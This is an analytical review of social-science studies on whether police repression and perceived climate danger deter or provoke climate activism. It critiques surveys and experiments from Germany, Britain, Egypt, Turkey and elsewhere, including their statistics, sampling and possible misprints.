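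### Why punishment might deter people, and why it might not

According to the deterrence account, people decide whether to protest by weighing the personal risks against what their participation would achieve. On this view, a higher chance of arrest or a harsher penalty makes staying at home more attractive, because one more person outside a coal plant makes almost no difference to the climate.

On the backlash account, punishment gives people a new reason to protest. A student who was worried only about coal may now also be angry at the police, feel closer to the arrested protesters, and see supporting them as a duty.

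The risk of arrest or police violence can both deter and provoke the same person. The sociologists Karl-Dieter Opp and Wolfgang Roehl argued in 1990 that punishment directly discourages protest because it is unpleasant, but can indirectly encourage it. In their study of German opponents of nuclear power, those who had experienced or expected police brutality were more willing to protest. They also felt more alienated from the political system and expected more approval from people close to them. The overall effect of a crackdown therefore depends on which influence is stronger, and this can differ between people.

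A crackdown can also end a protest without changing anyone's mind. Molinario and colleagues describe a group in the Polish Carpathians that blocked logging roads for more than 800 days. The protesters carried on after a tractor driver pushed into them with a plough and a masked man attacked them with a baseball bat. Police and the state forestry service ended the blockade in July 2023 by forcibly removing the protesters.

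### How a crowd becomes more radical

The elaborated social identity model of crowd behaviour explains how backlash can arise during a protest. The psychologists Stephen Reicher, John Drury and Clifford Stott developed it from studies of real crowds. It is based on the idea that people judge what behaviour is acceptable by their sense of who "we" are, which can change within an afternoon.

In a hypothetical protest of 300 people outside a coal plant, twenty plan to sit in the road. The other 280 have come to hold banners on the pavement and see the twenty as a different, rather extreme sort of protester. The police see one dangerous crowd and drive everyone back with batons.

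The people with banners have broken no law, so they regard this treatment as illegitimate. Because the police have treated them and the twenty alike, they come to see everyone on their side of the police line as one group. Sitting in the road, which looked extreme an hour ago, begins to look like a reasonable defence of the right to protest. Seeing others stand firm also makes people feel more able to resist. If many of them refuse to move, the police conclude that they were right about the crowd and use more force, which strengthens the new shared identity. Some of the 280 may go home thinking of themselves as people who block roads.

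The model doesn't predict that all policing provokes people. If the officers had talked to the people with banners and carried away only the twenty, the two groups might have remained separate. The model also explains little about how a student who reads about the arrests at home would react. That student may become afraid without having felt the crowd's solidarity.

Some observations of environmental protest fit the model. When police in London evicted people protesting against a new link road, Drury and Reicher found that harsh treatment of peaceful protesters made them more determined. *How climate protesters perceive injustice and justify breaking the law* reports interviews with 106 people involved with Extinction Rebellion in the Netherlands, who mentioned treatment by the police among the injustices that motivated them. In surveys at Dutch protests, *From roadblocks to property damage*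 found that people who intended to join rule-breaking protests had less trust in democracy, judges and the police. Their treatment by the police may have reduced that trust, or people who already had little trust may be more willing to block roads.

### Protesters under repressive governments

Most early surveys of this question took place in countries where protest was far more dangerous than in Germany. *How Risk Perception Shapes Collective Action Intentions in Repressive Contexts* (Ayanian and Tausch, 2016) surveyed Egyptian activists online in August 2013, after the army removed President Mohamed Morsi and during protests in which security forces killed hundreds of people. Of the 146 people in the final sample, 88 belonged to the movement against Morsi and 58 to the movement against the military, whose members the security forces were targeting.

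Participants rated how likely protesters were to be injured, killed, arrested, tortured or sexually harassed. Those who saw more risk were angrier with the police and more confident that protest would strengthen the movement. This anger and confidence were both associated with greater willingness to protest. Each extra point of perceived risk on a five-point scale was indirectly associated with about 0.19 more points of willingness, through anger, confidence and other factors.

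Risk was linked to willingness through anger only among opponents of Morsi. Nearly all opponents of the military were already furious, so their anger varied too little to explain much of the difference in their willingness. In this group, which faced more danger, the remaining direct link between risk and willingness was negative (−0.18), as expected if risk deters people, but with 58 people it could easily be due to chance.

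In the Egyptian study, activist identity predicted neither how much importance people attached to the risks nor their willingness to act. Ayanian and Tausch suspected that this was because almost everyone in the anti-military group identified strongly with the movement. Uysal and colleagues mistakenly cite the study as evidence that activist identity makes people more willing to protest by making the risks seem less important.

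A larger study, *Resistance in Repressive Contexts* (Ayanian, Tausch and colleagues, 2020), surveyed 852 people in Russia, Ukraine, Hong Kong and Turkey, most of them already involved in protest or likely to be. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Turkish participants rated the likelihood of arrest at 4.35 on average and the likelihood of being killed at 3.34.

In the pooled data from the four surveys, with past protest held constant, people one standard deviation higher in perceived risk were 0.40 standard deviations higher in outrage. Each additional standard deviation of outrage was associated with 0.13 standard deviations more willingness to act. The indirect link between perceived risk and willingness through outrage was therefore about 0.05 (0.40 × 0.13). Adding the links through identity, moral obligation and the belief that protest builds the movement brings the total to 0.16, a modest backlash.

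Perceived risk was associated even more strongly with fear (0.48) than with outrage, but people who felt more fear were about as willing to protest as those who felt less. Only in Russia was fear consistently associated with less willingness. In Turkey, more fearful people were slightly more willing to protest, perhaps because they also feared what the country would become if nobody resisted.

The Russian result is the least secure of the four. About 40% of Russian participants left the fear question blank, and those who had protested less were more likely to skip it. The researchers used a statistical method that includes incomplete answers. When they analysed only the 137 people who had answered everything, the indirect backlash was no longer statistically significant and the overall link between risk and willingness was almost zero (−0.04).

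A bigger problem with all five surveys is that recruiting through activist networks mostly misses people who have quit. If a crackdown frightens 600 of a movement's 1,000 supporters into giving up and makes the other 400 angrier and more determined, a researcher who recruits this way will mostly reach the 400 and conclude that the crackdown backfired, even though the movement lost more than half its supporters.

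But recruitment can't explain every finding of backlash. *Political repression motivates anti-government violence* reports studies with broader samples, some of them experiments, in which repression increased people's motivation to join both violent and non-violent dissent. These studies don't establish whether repression has the same effect on climate protest, where the authorities are rarely the main target of anger at first.

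### Whether repression stops concerned people from acting

Samples of the general public include people who have been deterred. *System Change, not Climate Change* (Uysal, Vestergren and colleagues, 2024) used surveys of 18,746 people in 12 countries from 2020 and 2021. Respondents rated their concern about environmental issues from 1 to 5. They also received a score from 0 to 4 based on whether they belonged to an environmental group and whether, in the last five years, they had signed a petition, given money or joined a protest about the environment.

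People who were more concerned about climate change took more action everywhere, but the difference was smaller in more repressive countries. Each extra point of concern went with 0.23 more actions in the less repressive countries and 0.13 more in the more repressive ones. Someone very concerned therefore took about 0.9 more actions than someone not concerned at all in the less repressive countries, and about 0.5 more in the more repressive ones. Repression seems to weaken the link between concern and action, which supports the view that the risk of arrest or violence deters activists.

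But the study in effect compares only three countries with nine others. It measured repression with a score for the use of force, on which a higher number means less repression. Russia, the Philippines and Thailand scored between 28 and 40, and the other nine countries scored between 72 and 82. The three also had poor scores for environmental policy, so any difference between the groups could be due to that, or to poverty or a weak tradition of environmental campaigning, rather than to repression. The use-of-force score also includes military spending and armed conflict, which have little to do with how police treat protesters.

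Only one of the four actions was protest, and signing a petition or giving money is safe in most of these countries. If fear of the police fully explained the effect, the effect should be concentrated in protest, but the combined score can't show whether it was. Because the study measured general concern about the environment, it also can't show whether people who fear for human survival are harder to deter.

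### British climate activists who have met with repression

The best recent evidence on climate activists comes from a survey of Extinction Rebellion UK's mailing list. Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues invited 160,103 subscribers to take part in December 2024 and January 2025, and analysed answers from 1,375. Among these respondents, 34% reported surveillance, 13% an arrest, 7% a fine and 1% time in jail.

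The survey distinguished repression people anticipated from repression they had experienced. It also separated rule-following action, such as approved marches and petitions, from non-violent rule-breaking, such as roadblocks and occupations. The second category is close to what Uysal and colleagues call confrontational action. The table shows the difference in willingness, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each characteristic, holding the others and past participation constant.

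| Characteristic | Rule-following action | Rule-breaking action |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced repression | −0.05 (n.s.) | 0.30 |
| Anticipated repression | −0.01 (n.s.) | 0.01 (n.s.) |
| Anger or outrage | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Contempt | 0.01 (n.s.) | 0.12 |
| Fear | 0.01 (n.s.) | −0.10 |
| Belief that one's own part matters | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Belief that protest will achieve its aims | 0.05 (n.s.) | 0.03 (n.s.) |
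| Environmental concern | 0.03 (n.s.) | 0.00 (n.s.) |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

People who had experienced more repression were clearly more willing to break the rules again. The model explained 16% of the variation in this willingness without the two measures of repression and 25% with them. Environmental concern explained almost none of it, probably because nearly everyone on the list is very concerned.

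Expecting repression made almost no overall difference. People who expected more of it felt more anger and contempt, which were associated with greater willingness to break the rules, but they also felt more fear, which was associated with less willingness. Each of these indirect links was about 0.02 or 0.03 of a standard deviation, so even the ones that favour protest add up to very little. The researchers mainly conclude that repression galvanises committed activists, but this is based almost entirely on the results for experienced repression.

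The link with experience may instead exist because police arrest people for blocking roads, so most people who have been arrested were already willing to block them. Adjusting for past participation accounts for this only if the measure captures how often each person had joined blockades in particular. A similar doubt applies to the link between expecting police trouble and confrontational action in the German surveys.

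Reduced fear appears to explain little of how an arrest emboldens people. People with more experience of repression were slightly less afraid, perhaps because they had found that a night in a cell is bearable, but by the published coefficients the difference in fear accounts for only about 0.01 of the 0.30.

Fewer than 1% of the people invited ended up in the analysis, and their median age was 63, so many may have been retired, with no job to lose. People who had left the mailing list, perhaps because the new laws frightened them, never received an invitation. Younger activists who had experienced more repression were less willing to take part in rule-following action, but still more willing to take part in rule-breaking action. The researchers did not expect the difference and say it needs replication. It could mean that young people who have been arrested lose faith in marches, or worry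 more about being seen at one.

Extinction Rebellion UK concluded that the legislation seems to have emboldened disruptive protesters and inhibited others. The survey can't support that conclusion because it took place only once, after both laws were in force, and there is no earlier measurement to compare it with.

### Two experiments on policing and climate protest

To test the effect of repression, Dono and colleagues randomly assigned British participants to read one of two versions of an invented news article about a climate protest. In one, police were aggressive, which the article presented as a deliberate new approach. In the other, police treated protesters respectfully and escorted them. A second article described climate protest as either effective or ineffective. The first experiment had 169 participants with an average age of 21, and the second had 267 with an average age of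 41.

People who read the articles about aggressive police thought protest was riskier, by 1.06 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.64 in the second. But they were no more or less willing to join either rule-following or rule-breaking protest. The second experiment was designed to detect differences of about 0.36 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a smaller deterrent or backlash effect.

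Reading about aggressive police made people angrier than reading about respectful police. Outrage averaged 4.22 out of 5 compared with 2.63 in the first experiment, and 3.38 compared with 2.72 in the second. In the first experiment, people who read about aggressive police were also less confident that their own contribution would matter (2.89 compared with 3.16). In the second, they were less confident that protest would build the movement (2.92 compared with 3.16).

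Dono and colleagues conclude that repression can spur people to act by provoking outrage. In the first experiment, they estimate that outrage raised willingness to take rule-following action by 0.56 points. Yet overall willingness hardly differed between the groups, so if the estimate is right, something else must have reduced it by about as much. The loss of confidence is too small to explain this, since it would account for only 0.27 points even if each lost point lowered willingness by a full point. A simpler explanation is that people who are easily outraged by the police were already keener on protest. Assigning the articles at random does not rule this out, because the researchers could not also assign outrage.

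The article about effectiveness didn't clearly increase willingness either, although it convinced people that protest works. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance for rule-following action in the first experiment (p = 0.057) and did not appear in the second. This is a problem for the view that people will act once they believe action works, and for both accounts of repression. Reading one article may be too weak an experience to change people's willingness to act. The researchers suggest asking about a specific upcoming demonstration instead of protest in general.

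### When deterrence or backlash is more likely

How strongly people already identify with the climate movement probably matters most. In the first experiment, the article about aggressive police raised outrage by 2.46 points among people who identified strongly with the movement and by 0.93 among those who identified weakly. In the second, the increases were 1.19 and 0.48 points. Outrage didn't make either group measurably more willing to protest, but if there is a backlash, it should come mainly from those who identify strongly. A crackdown could then leave a movement smaller and more radical.

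The backlash account centers on whether people think the punishment is fair. Someone who thinks people should be imprisoned for blocking ambulances won't be outraged when a judge imprisons them. *'Nothing to lose or a world to win'* stresses that two people in the same country can judge the same repression very differently. The British experiments can't separate the effect of fairness from that of severity, because the aggressive police in the article were both harsher and easier to condemn. A better test would compare a severe sentence that most people think is fair with a mild one that they think is unfair.

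Ayanian and colleagues suggest that increasingly severe repression can strengthen people's belief in a movement up to a point, beyond which it exhausts activists' resources and they lose hope. No study of climate activists has located that point. The Extinction Rebellion survey could not have done so because only 1% of its respondents had been to jail.

The type of government matters too, but the evidence is mixed. The four-country survey of protesters, which included Russia, found some signs of backlash, yet Russia was also one of the three repressive countries where concern was less likely to lead to action. These findings are compatible because the first describes people who already protest and the second describes the public. Dono and colleagues, drawing on *Collective Action Under Repressive Conditions* (2025), add that people who have lived with repression for a long time may stop being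 shocked by it. A baton charge might therefore cause more outrage in Berlin than in Moscow.

Age and income affect how much a person has to lose. A conviction could end a trainee teacher's career, while a retired teacher might only be fined. But Molinario and colleagues describe activists who block roads alone or in pairs and say they fear the consequences much less than they fear the climate crisis.

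## Four German studies that compare existential and political risk

Some activists say they fear the climate crisis more than the police. In four German studies in 2023, Uysal and colleagues measured both perceived risks in the same people. They asked whether people who see more danger in climate change are more willing to act, and whether people who expect arrest or police violence are less willing.

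In the two surveys, people who saw more danger in climate change were more willing to take non-confrontational action, and people who expected more trouble with the police were, if anything, more willing to take confrontational action. The other two studies are experiments that tried to change both beliefs with invented news articles. Neither experiment changed people's willingness to act, but both had very little chance of detecting an effect of the size the surveys suggest.

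### Who took part

The researchers sent survey links to mailing lists for psychology students at Friedrich Schiller University Jena, posted them on social media, and shared them with people they knew. Of the 1,027 participants, about 73% were women and 82% lived in the former East Germany. The average age was between 24 and 26 in each study. On a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right), the average political position ranged from 2.5 to 3.8.

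The researchers wanted a sample rich in activists, but most participants were probably sympathetic students rather than committed campaigners. In both surveys, activist identity averaged about 2.5, below the midpoint of the 1-to-5 scale. This helps in studying deterrence, because the sample includes people who might not take part in activism, whom surveys of activist mailing lists tend to miss.

Some people may have answered both the first and second surveys. The first ran in January 2023 and the second in January and February, with similar recruitment. The second survey's entry criteria (living in Germany, speaking fluent German and being over 18) did not exclude people who had answered the first. If many people answered both, the second survey confirms the first less strongly than it appears to.

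### The first survey

In the first survey, 325 participants rated their chances of facing arrest and police violence if they joined climate action. They used a five-point scale, where 5 meant the highest likelihood.

Participants then rated their willingness to do six things: join an organisation, send a protest letter, boycott products such as meat, attend a demonstration, join a protest that demands commitment, and help to block factories. Only the last two are confrontational. The researchers averaged the six answers into one score.

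The table shows the regression coefficients for both surveys, in points on the five-point scale of willingness. The standard errors in brackets indicate how much each coefficient would typically vary from sample to sample.

| Characteristic | First survey: all actions | Second survey: non-confrontational | Second survey: confrontational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activist identity | 0.64 (0.04) | 0.51 (0.05) | 0.65 (0.06) |
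| Perceived existential risk | 0.34 (0.05) | 0.33 (0.06) | 0.12 (0.06), n.s. |
| Perceived political risk | 0.04 (0.04), n.s. | 0.08 (0.05), n.s. | 0.17 (0.05) |
| Collective efficacy | 0.09 (0.05), n.s. | 0.09 (0.07), n.s. | 0.02 (0.07), n.s. |
| Participative efficacy | −0.05 (0.04), n.s. | 0.09 (0.05), n.s. | −0.05 (0.06), n.s. |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

In the first survey, people who scored one point higher on perceived existential risk were about a third of a point more willing to act. The five characteristics together explained 59% of the variation in willingness. By a calculation from the published results, about 5 of those 59 percentage points depend on existential risk alone and about 27 on activist identity alone. The rest is shared, because people who score high on one characteristic tend to score high on others. The comparison is tilted towards identity because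 the identity questions overlap with activism and the existential-risk scale has a ceiling.

Perceived political risk made no detectable difference. The published correlation table gives it a correlation of 0.72 with willingness, the same as for activist identity, but this is almost certainly a misprint. The regression results imply about 0.28. People who expected more trouble with the police were therefore somewhat more willing to act, mostly because people who see themselves as activists expect more trouble.

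Neither kind of efficacy predicted willingness once the researchers controlled for identity and the two risks. This fits poorly with the view that people act when they are confident that action works. But activists also tend to be more confident, so the estimated effect of identity may include some of the effect of efficacy.

### The Turkish survey behind the questions

The questions about both risks come from earlier research in Turkey. Uysal, Acar and colleagues (2022), in *‘To Participate or Not Participate, That’s the Question’*, surveyed 162 people in October and November 2019, shortly after the global climate strikes that September. Some were activists and others had never joined a strike. Their climate questions, unlike the German ones, included the likelihood of climate change "bringing the end of humanity".

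The Turkish results resemble those of the first German survey. Each extra point of perceived climate risk was associated with 0.39 more points of willingness to join a sit-in, a march or a public statement. The perceived likelihood of punishment had no detectable link with willingness (0.12, p = 0.172), although people in Turkey thought punishment more likely than people in Germany did. The Turkish analysis did not include activist identity. Moral obligation, the feeling that staying away would trouble one's conscience, was the strongest predictor.

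The Turkish researchers also asked how much each risk mattered to people's decisions, which the German studies left out. A student might expect arrests but not mind much, or think arrest unlikely but stay at home because a conviction would be a disaster. The researchers separately surveyed 258 people from universities that the Turkish government had closed after the attempted coup of 2016. Those who said the risks mattered more to their decision were slightly less willing to protest for their rights, but those who thought the risks more likely were not. Among the climate respondents, even the importance of the risks made no detectable difference. Because the German studies measured only likelihood, they could have missed some deterrence.

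### Marches and blockades

The second German survey, with 298 participants, measured willingness to take the two kinds of action separately. People were much more willing to take non-confrontational action (an average of 3.28) than confrontational action (2.33), which included damaging property. But people who were more willing to take one kind also tended to be more willing to take the other (a correlation of 0.65).

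Existential risk was clearly associated with willingness to take non-confrontational action. Its link with confrontational action was about a third as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068). Political risk was significantly associated with confrontational action (p = 0.002), but its link with non-confrontational action was weaker and not significant (p = 0.102). Uysal and colleagues conclude that the two risks play distinct roles.

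That conclusion depends on differences between the links, but one link being significant and another not doesn't show that the two differ. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) shows that two runs of the same experiment could easily produce p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. Estimates with those p-values are only about 1.1 standard errors apart, and researchers usually look for a gap of about two before they treat a difference as real.

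For existential risk, the gap between the two kinds of action is 0.33 − 0.12 = 0.21 points. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.06² + 0.06²), or about 0.085, so the gap would be about 2.5 standard errors. For political risk, the gap is 0.17 − 0.08 = 0.09 points. On the same assumption, its standard error would be about 0.071, so the gap would be about 1.3 standard errors.

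These figures are approximate because the same 298 people supplied both estimates. People who are keener on marching than the model predicts are usually keener on blockades too, so the gaps are more precise than these figures imply. Adjusting for this with the published correlations raises the gaps to about 3.1 and 1.6 standard errors. There is therefore fairly good evidence that existential risk is more strongly linked to marching and organising than to blocking and occupying, but only weak evidence that political risk is more strongly linked to blockades.

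It is also unclear whether political risk predicts confrontational action better than existential risk does. The estimates are 0.17 for political risk and 0.12 for existential risk, and they differ by less than one standard error.

The result for existential risk may partly reflect the scale, which mostly separates people who are sure that climate change will do harm from people who are less sure. Being sure may be enough to lead someone to join a demonstration, but nearly everyone who is sure still wouldn't damage property.

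### People who plan a blockade expect arrest

Suppose two students, Felix and Hanna, both think that someone has a 1% chance of arrest at a march and a 50% chance at a blockade. Felix only goes to marches, and Hanna is planning a blockade. When they answer the survey question about how likely they are to be arrested if they take part in "action against the climate crisis", each thinks of their own plans, so Felix answers 1 and Hanna answers 3.

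The survey then records that the student who expects arrest is more willing to join a blockade. But Hanna expects arrest because she already plans to join one, so the expectation did not cause her willingness. The definition of confrontational action makes this problem worse, because it covers actions where people expect the police to intervene.

Past protest experience could produce the same pattern. Someone whom the police have dragged away from blockades will expect rough treatment and may well be willing to go again. The German surveys did not adjust for past protest.

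The survey of Extinction Rebellion subscribers by Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues avoids much of this problem. The researchers asked how likely "climate protesters in the UK" were to face repression, so the answers depended less on each person's own plans. People who expected more repression were hardly more willing to break the rules. The researchers add that surveys of this kind may also show a link because people who intend to break the law describe the authorities as more threatening to justify themselves.

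Uysal and colleagues suggest instead that activists who expect the police to use the same force against everyone might as well choose a blockade, since it is no riskier than a march and may put more pressure on the government. Some may also see confrontation as self-defence. This explanation is plausible for people who have seen the police charge a peaceful march, as the crowd model describes. But it assumes people think marching is about as risky as blocking a factory, and the survey did not ask about the two separately. Asking everyone to rate the chance of arrest at a march and at a blockade would test the explanation and also remove the problem with Felix and Hanna.

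### What the mediation analyses add

Uysal and colleagues also used mediation analysis, which divides the link between two variables into a part that runs through a third variable and a part that does not. In their model, seeing oneself as an activist makes climate change seem more dangerous, which in turn makes one more willing to act. To measure this path, researchers multiply the strength of the link between identity and perceived danger by the strength of the link between perceived danger and willingness.

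In the first survey, existential risk accounted for 0.16 points, or about 17%, of the total link between identity and willingness. Political risk accounted for 0.02 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The second survey gave these results:

| Route from identity to willingness | Non-confrontational | Confrontational |
|---|---|---|
| Through existential risk | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Through political risk | 0.07 | 0.07 |

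The researchers emphasise that the route through existential risk is stronger than the route through political risk for non-confrontational action, and weaker for confrontational action. But the differences are only 0.02 and 0.03, and each route has a standard error of 0.03 or 0.04. The route through political risk is also the same size for both kinds of action, which counts against the idea that it leads specifically to confrontation.

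One of these results, the route estimated at 0.04, may not be statistically significant. Its published 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values) runs from 0.00 to 0.19. This is identical to the interval for the route estimated at 0.09 and is probably a copying error. With a standard error of 0.03, the interval should run from about −0.02 to 0.10, which includes zero.

A mediation analysis also can't show whether identity or perceived danger comes first. *That's a Lot to Process! Pitfalls of Popular Path Models* explains that neither reversing the arrows in such a model nor comparing how well different versions fit the data shows which version is correct.

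Data Colada, a blog about research methods, also warns that when researchers leave out a mediator that correlates with the one they include, their estimate for the included mediator will contain some of the omitted one's effect. Anger and moral obligation may be such mediators here, because people who identify as activists probably feel more of both, and the German surveys measured neither. Uysal and colleagues accept that these analyses can't establish causes and present them as exploratory.

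### The invented articles

The third study was a randomised experiment run in May and June 2023. Participants first answered questions about activist identity and efficacy. Each then read one of four versions of a newspaper article, which described the danger from climate change as high or low and the risk to protesters as high or low. The researchers chose newspaper articles because Germans trust the news more than people in most of Europe do. After reading, participants rated both risks, as a manipulation check, and stated how willing they were to take each kind of action.

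The article about high climate danger quoted a fictitious researcher on melting Alpine glaciers, a tripling of extreme weather in Germany, and fires and floods that speed up extinctions. In the reassuring version, the effects of climate change would be "far smaller than expected" and warming would stop at 1.4 °C even if people carried on as usual. Many students who follow climate news would probably have found that hard to believe.

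Neither passage mentioned human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Even if the passages had changed people's answers, the experiment would have tested the effect of reading about more or less severe environmental damage, not about a threat to human survival.

In the high-risk article about protest, police in Berlin used pepper spray and tear gas on thousands of peaceful demonstrators and put several in hospital. Courts across Europe were also sentencing more activists. In the low-risk version, a change in the law restricted police attacks, so people could protest "freely and safely", and a record number joined a peaceful demonstration.

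These versions differ in more than risk. A record turnout suggests the movement is growing, which could encourage readers even if they don't worry about the police. An attack on peaceful people could make readers angry as well as afraid. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of danger from the effects of confidence and outrage, and these effects could cancel out.

The fourth study, in June 2023, used the same passages about protest but varied how soon the worst effects of climate change would arrive. One version put them in the next few years and ended "We don't have time." The other put them further off and ended "We still have time to act." The versions therefore differed in both when the effects would arrive and how preventable they seemed. A reader of the first version might feel more urgency but also conclude that it is too late, and these reactions could have opposite effects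 on willingness to engage in activism.

The reassuring version also told readers that extreme forest fires and floods had not yet reached Europe. Readers who remembered the deadly floods in western Germany in July 2021 would have known this was false.

### What the experiments found

Neither experiment significantly changed perceived existential risk. In the third study, the alarming article raised it by only 0.06 points compared with the reassuring one, which could easily be chance (p = 0.432). In the fourth, the difference between the articles about near and distant danger was not significant (p = 0.18). We can therefore learn almost nothing from these experiments about whether a greater sense of existential danger makes people more willing to protest.

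The articles about protest moved perceived political risk slightly, but people's willingness to act hardly differed:

| Average on a scale from 1 to 5 | Low-risk article | High-risk article | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third study: perceived political risk | 2.39 | 2.63 | +0.24 |
| Third study: non-confrontational action | 3.37 | 3.39 | +0.02 |
| Third study: confrontational action | 2.37 | 2.28 | −0.09 |
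| Fourth study: perceived political risk | 2.36 | 2.68 | +0.32 |
| Fourth study: non-confrontational action | 3.48 | 3.55 | +0.07 |
| Fourth study: confrontational action | 2.52 | 2.41 | −0.11 |

Uysal and colleagues report p < 0.001 for both changes in perceived political risk, but this can't be right for the third study. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks everyone's answers and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. With 182 participants in two equal groups, the published test statistic of 3,583 gives a p-value of about 0.12. The same formula gives about 0.43 for existential risk in that study, which matches the published value. It is therefore uncertain whether the article in the third study changed anyone's mind about the police. In the fourth study, the change in perceived political risk gives a p-value of about 0.007, so that article probably had an effect.

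The third study appears to contain another misprint. Its test statistic for non-confrontational action, 5,827, is identical to the one in the fourth study and would imply a large difference between the groups, but their averages were almost the same (3.37 and 3.39).

In the third study, the researchers analyzed 182 of the 492 participants, after removing those with missing answers and those who spent too little time on the article. Removing people who barely read the article makes sense, but it can undo some of the benefit of random assignment. If nervous students were more likely to stop reading the account of tear gas than the other group's article, the two groups would no longer be comparable.

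### Why the null result says little

If the link in the second survey is entirely causal, each extra point of perceived political risk makes people 0.17 points more willing to take confrontational action. The third study raised perceived political risk by 0.24 points, so on this assumption it should have raised willingness by about 0.04 points (0.24 × 0.17).

The experiment could not have detected such a small change. With about 91 people in each group, the difference in average willingness has a standard error of about 0.17 points, four times the predicted effect. The researchers adjusted for activist identity, which reduces the standard error to roughly 0.12, still three times the predicted effect. An experiment would need about 25,000 participants, or about 12,000 with the adjustment, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.04 points.

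The researchers had calculated that 128 participants would be enough, based on the smallest correlation between risk and action in their surveys. A correlation of that size corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation between two groups. But the correlation describes people across the whole range of perceived risk of arrest, and the article moved average perceived risk by only a quarter of a standard deviation. The article's effect on willingness was therefore bound to be much smaller than the calculation assumed.

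The experiments can't rule out deterrence either. In both, people who read about police violence were slightly less willing to take confrontational action. Combining the two gives a difference of about −0.10 points, with a plausible range of about −0.32 to +0.12. That range includes the small increase predicted from the survey results, no effect, and a decrease several times larger than the predicted increase.

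The British experiments by Dono and colleagues also failed to change people's overall willingness to protest. These experiments are more informative because their articles changed perceived risk much more than the German articles, which changed it by only about 0.25 and 0.36 standard deviations.

### A student poster from Jena

*How risk perceptions related to climate crisis and repression influence climate activism*, by Hermsdorf, Lomidze and Salah, is a student project that Uysal supervised. It almost certainly describes the same data as the third study, since both have 182 participants and the same dates, average age and political position. It therefore doesn't count as independent confirmation.

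The poster reports that the articles about climate danger did not affect willingness to act (p = 0.648), a result the main article gives only in its appendix. The lack of effect is to be expected, since those articles did not change how dangerous people thought climate change was.

The students predicted that people who read about greater protest risk would be more willing to act, while the published article examines whether greater political risk goes with less willingness. Both predictions are reasonable because researchers have found evidence of both backlash and deterrence.

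The poster also includes "collective impatience" and emotions such as anger and fear in its regressions. Activist identity, impatience and perceived protest risk predicted confrontational action, while only identity and impatience predicted non-confrontational action. The students report no effect of perceived climate risk, but Uysal and colleagues report that existential risk did predict non-confrontational action in the third study. The results probably differ because the two analyses control for different variables. If so, much of the apparent effect of existential risk may come from impatience or emotion, but this is only a possibility, given the sample of 182 people and so many overlapping predictors.

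### How the researchers explain the results

Uysal and colleagues suggest that, apart from the already high level of concern in Germany, the problem may be that one invented article is too weak to change such a deep-seated belief. They recommend trying interactive methods or short stories about specific situations. Hermsdorf and colleagues suggest videos, and note that they could not control where participants filled in the survey.

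Uysal and colleagues think the articles in their experiments defined political risk too narrowly, as police violence and legal penalties. Activists also risk burnout, exclusion by people around them, and mockery from those who resent do-gooders. These risks deserve study, and some probably affect more activists than arrest does. But they don't explain why willingness hardly changed. The articles barely changed how likely people thought arrest and police violence were, which is enough to explain the result.

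The researchers acknowledge that their participants were mostly young students who care more about the climate than the general public does, and that results from Germany may not apply elsewhere. They suspect that under a harsher government, identifying as an activist would protect people less against fear, and fewer would turn to confrontation. They recommend interviewing activists, which could reveal what people like Hanna think of when they rate their chance of arrest. All four studies measured willingness rather than behaviour, so they could understate how much fear of arrest deters people.

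### The claim that risk "determined" the choice of tactics

The studies do not show that the kind of risk people perceived "determined the transition" between confrontational and non-confrontational action, as the article's abstract claims. Participants answered each survey only once, so the surveys could not show whether anyone switched from marches to blockades or back. The experiments could have shown that one belief causes a change in willingness, but they did not. The abstract's next sentence acknowledges that the researchers found no causal links.

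In the second survey, most people who were willing to block factories were also willing to march, and the researchers describe both as parts of the same repertoire, although the word "transition" also suggests that people choose one kind of action over the other. To find out what makes someone move from one to the other, researchers would need to follow the same people through several months of protest and record what they expected beforehand, what they did, and what the police did.

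The studies also do not show whether fear for the future can outweigh fear of arrest. The regressions estimate the link between each risk and willingness while holding the other risk constant. A student who scores 5 on both risks faces the conflict that interests the researchers. To test whether a high chance of arrest deters that student less than it deters someone who sees little danger in climate change, the researchers would need to add an interaction term, which allows the link between arrest and willingness to vary with perceived existential risk. The published regressions for the two surveys have no such term. The researchers did test for interactions between the articles in the third study and found none, but those articles had not changed perceived existential risk. Uysal and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could run the test on the surveys.

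## Experiments that try to raise the sense of danger

The German experiments could not show whether a greater sense of danger makes people more willing to protest, because the articles they used hardly changed how dangerous readers thought climate change was. Other researchers have frightened or angered people with a short writing task, a blog post or a film. Their experiments suggest that it is fairly easy to frighten people for a few minutes but much harder to make them more willing to act.

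These experiments tested threat appeals, which are messages that stress danger to move people to act. The messages described dangers such as floods, dying coral reefs and villages lost to the sea. None of the experiments told participants that climate change could end humanity. The closest was a Canadian experiment in which environmentalists read about a "code red for humanity".

### Imagining the future

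Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, asked Americans who accepted that humans contribute to climate change to imagine how it might turn out. In the first of two experiments, with 413 people, one group imagined a future in which nobody had dealt with the problem. They chose three pictures from a set of ten that included a dying coral reef, then wrote about this future for at least three minutes. A second group did the same for a future in which people had dealt with it. A third group skipped the task. Everyone rated their hope, their fear and their intention to take eight actions, from joining disruptive protests to saving energy at home.

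The second experiment, with about 440 people, added a group who wrote about the state of the Earth today. The table shows the averages on scales from 1 to 7.

| Task | Fear, first experiment | Intentions, first experiment | Fear, second experiment | Intentions, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined a bad future | 4.15 | 3.80 | 4.40 | 3.96 |
| Imagined a good future | 3.80 | 4.01 | 3.39 | 3.62 |
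| Wrote about the present | – | – | 4.22 | 3.93 |
| No task | 3.81 | 3.63 | 3.43 | 3.35 |

The manipulation check succeeded because people described the bad future as far less desirable than the good one. But the check covered only the world they had imagined. A person can describe a flooded city vividly without thinking it any more likely than before, so the check doesn't show that anyone's sense of danger changed.

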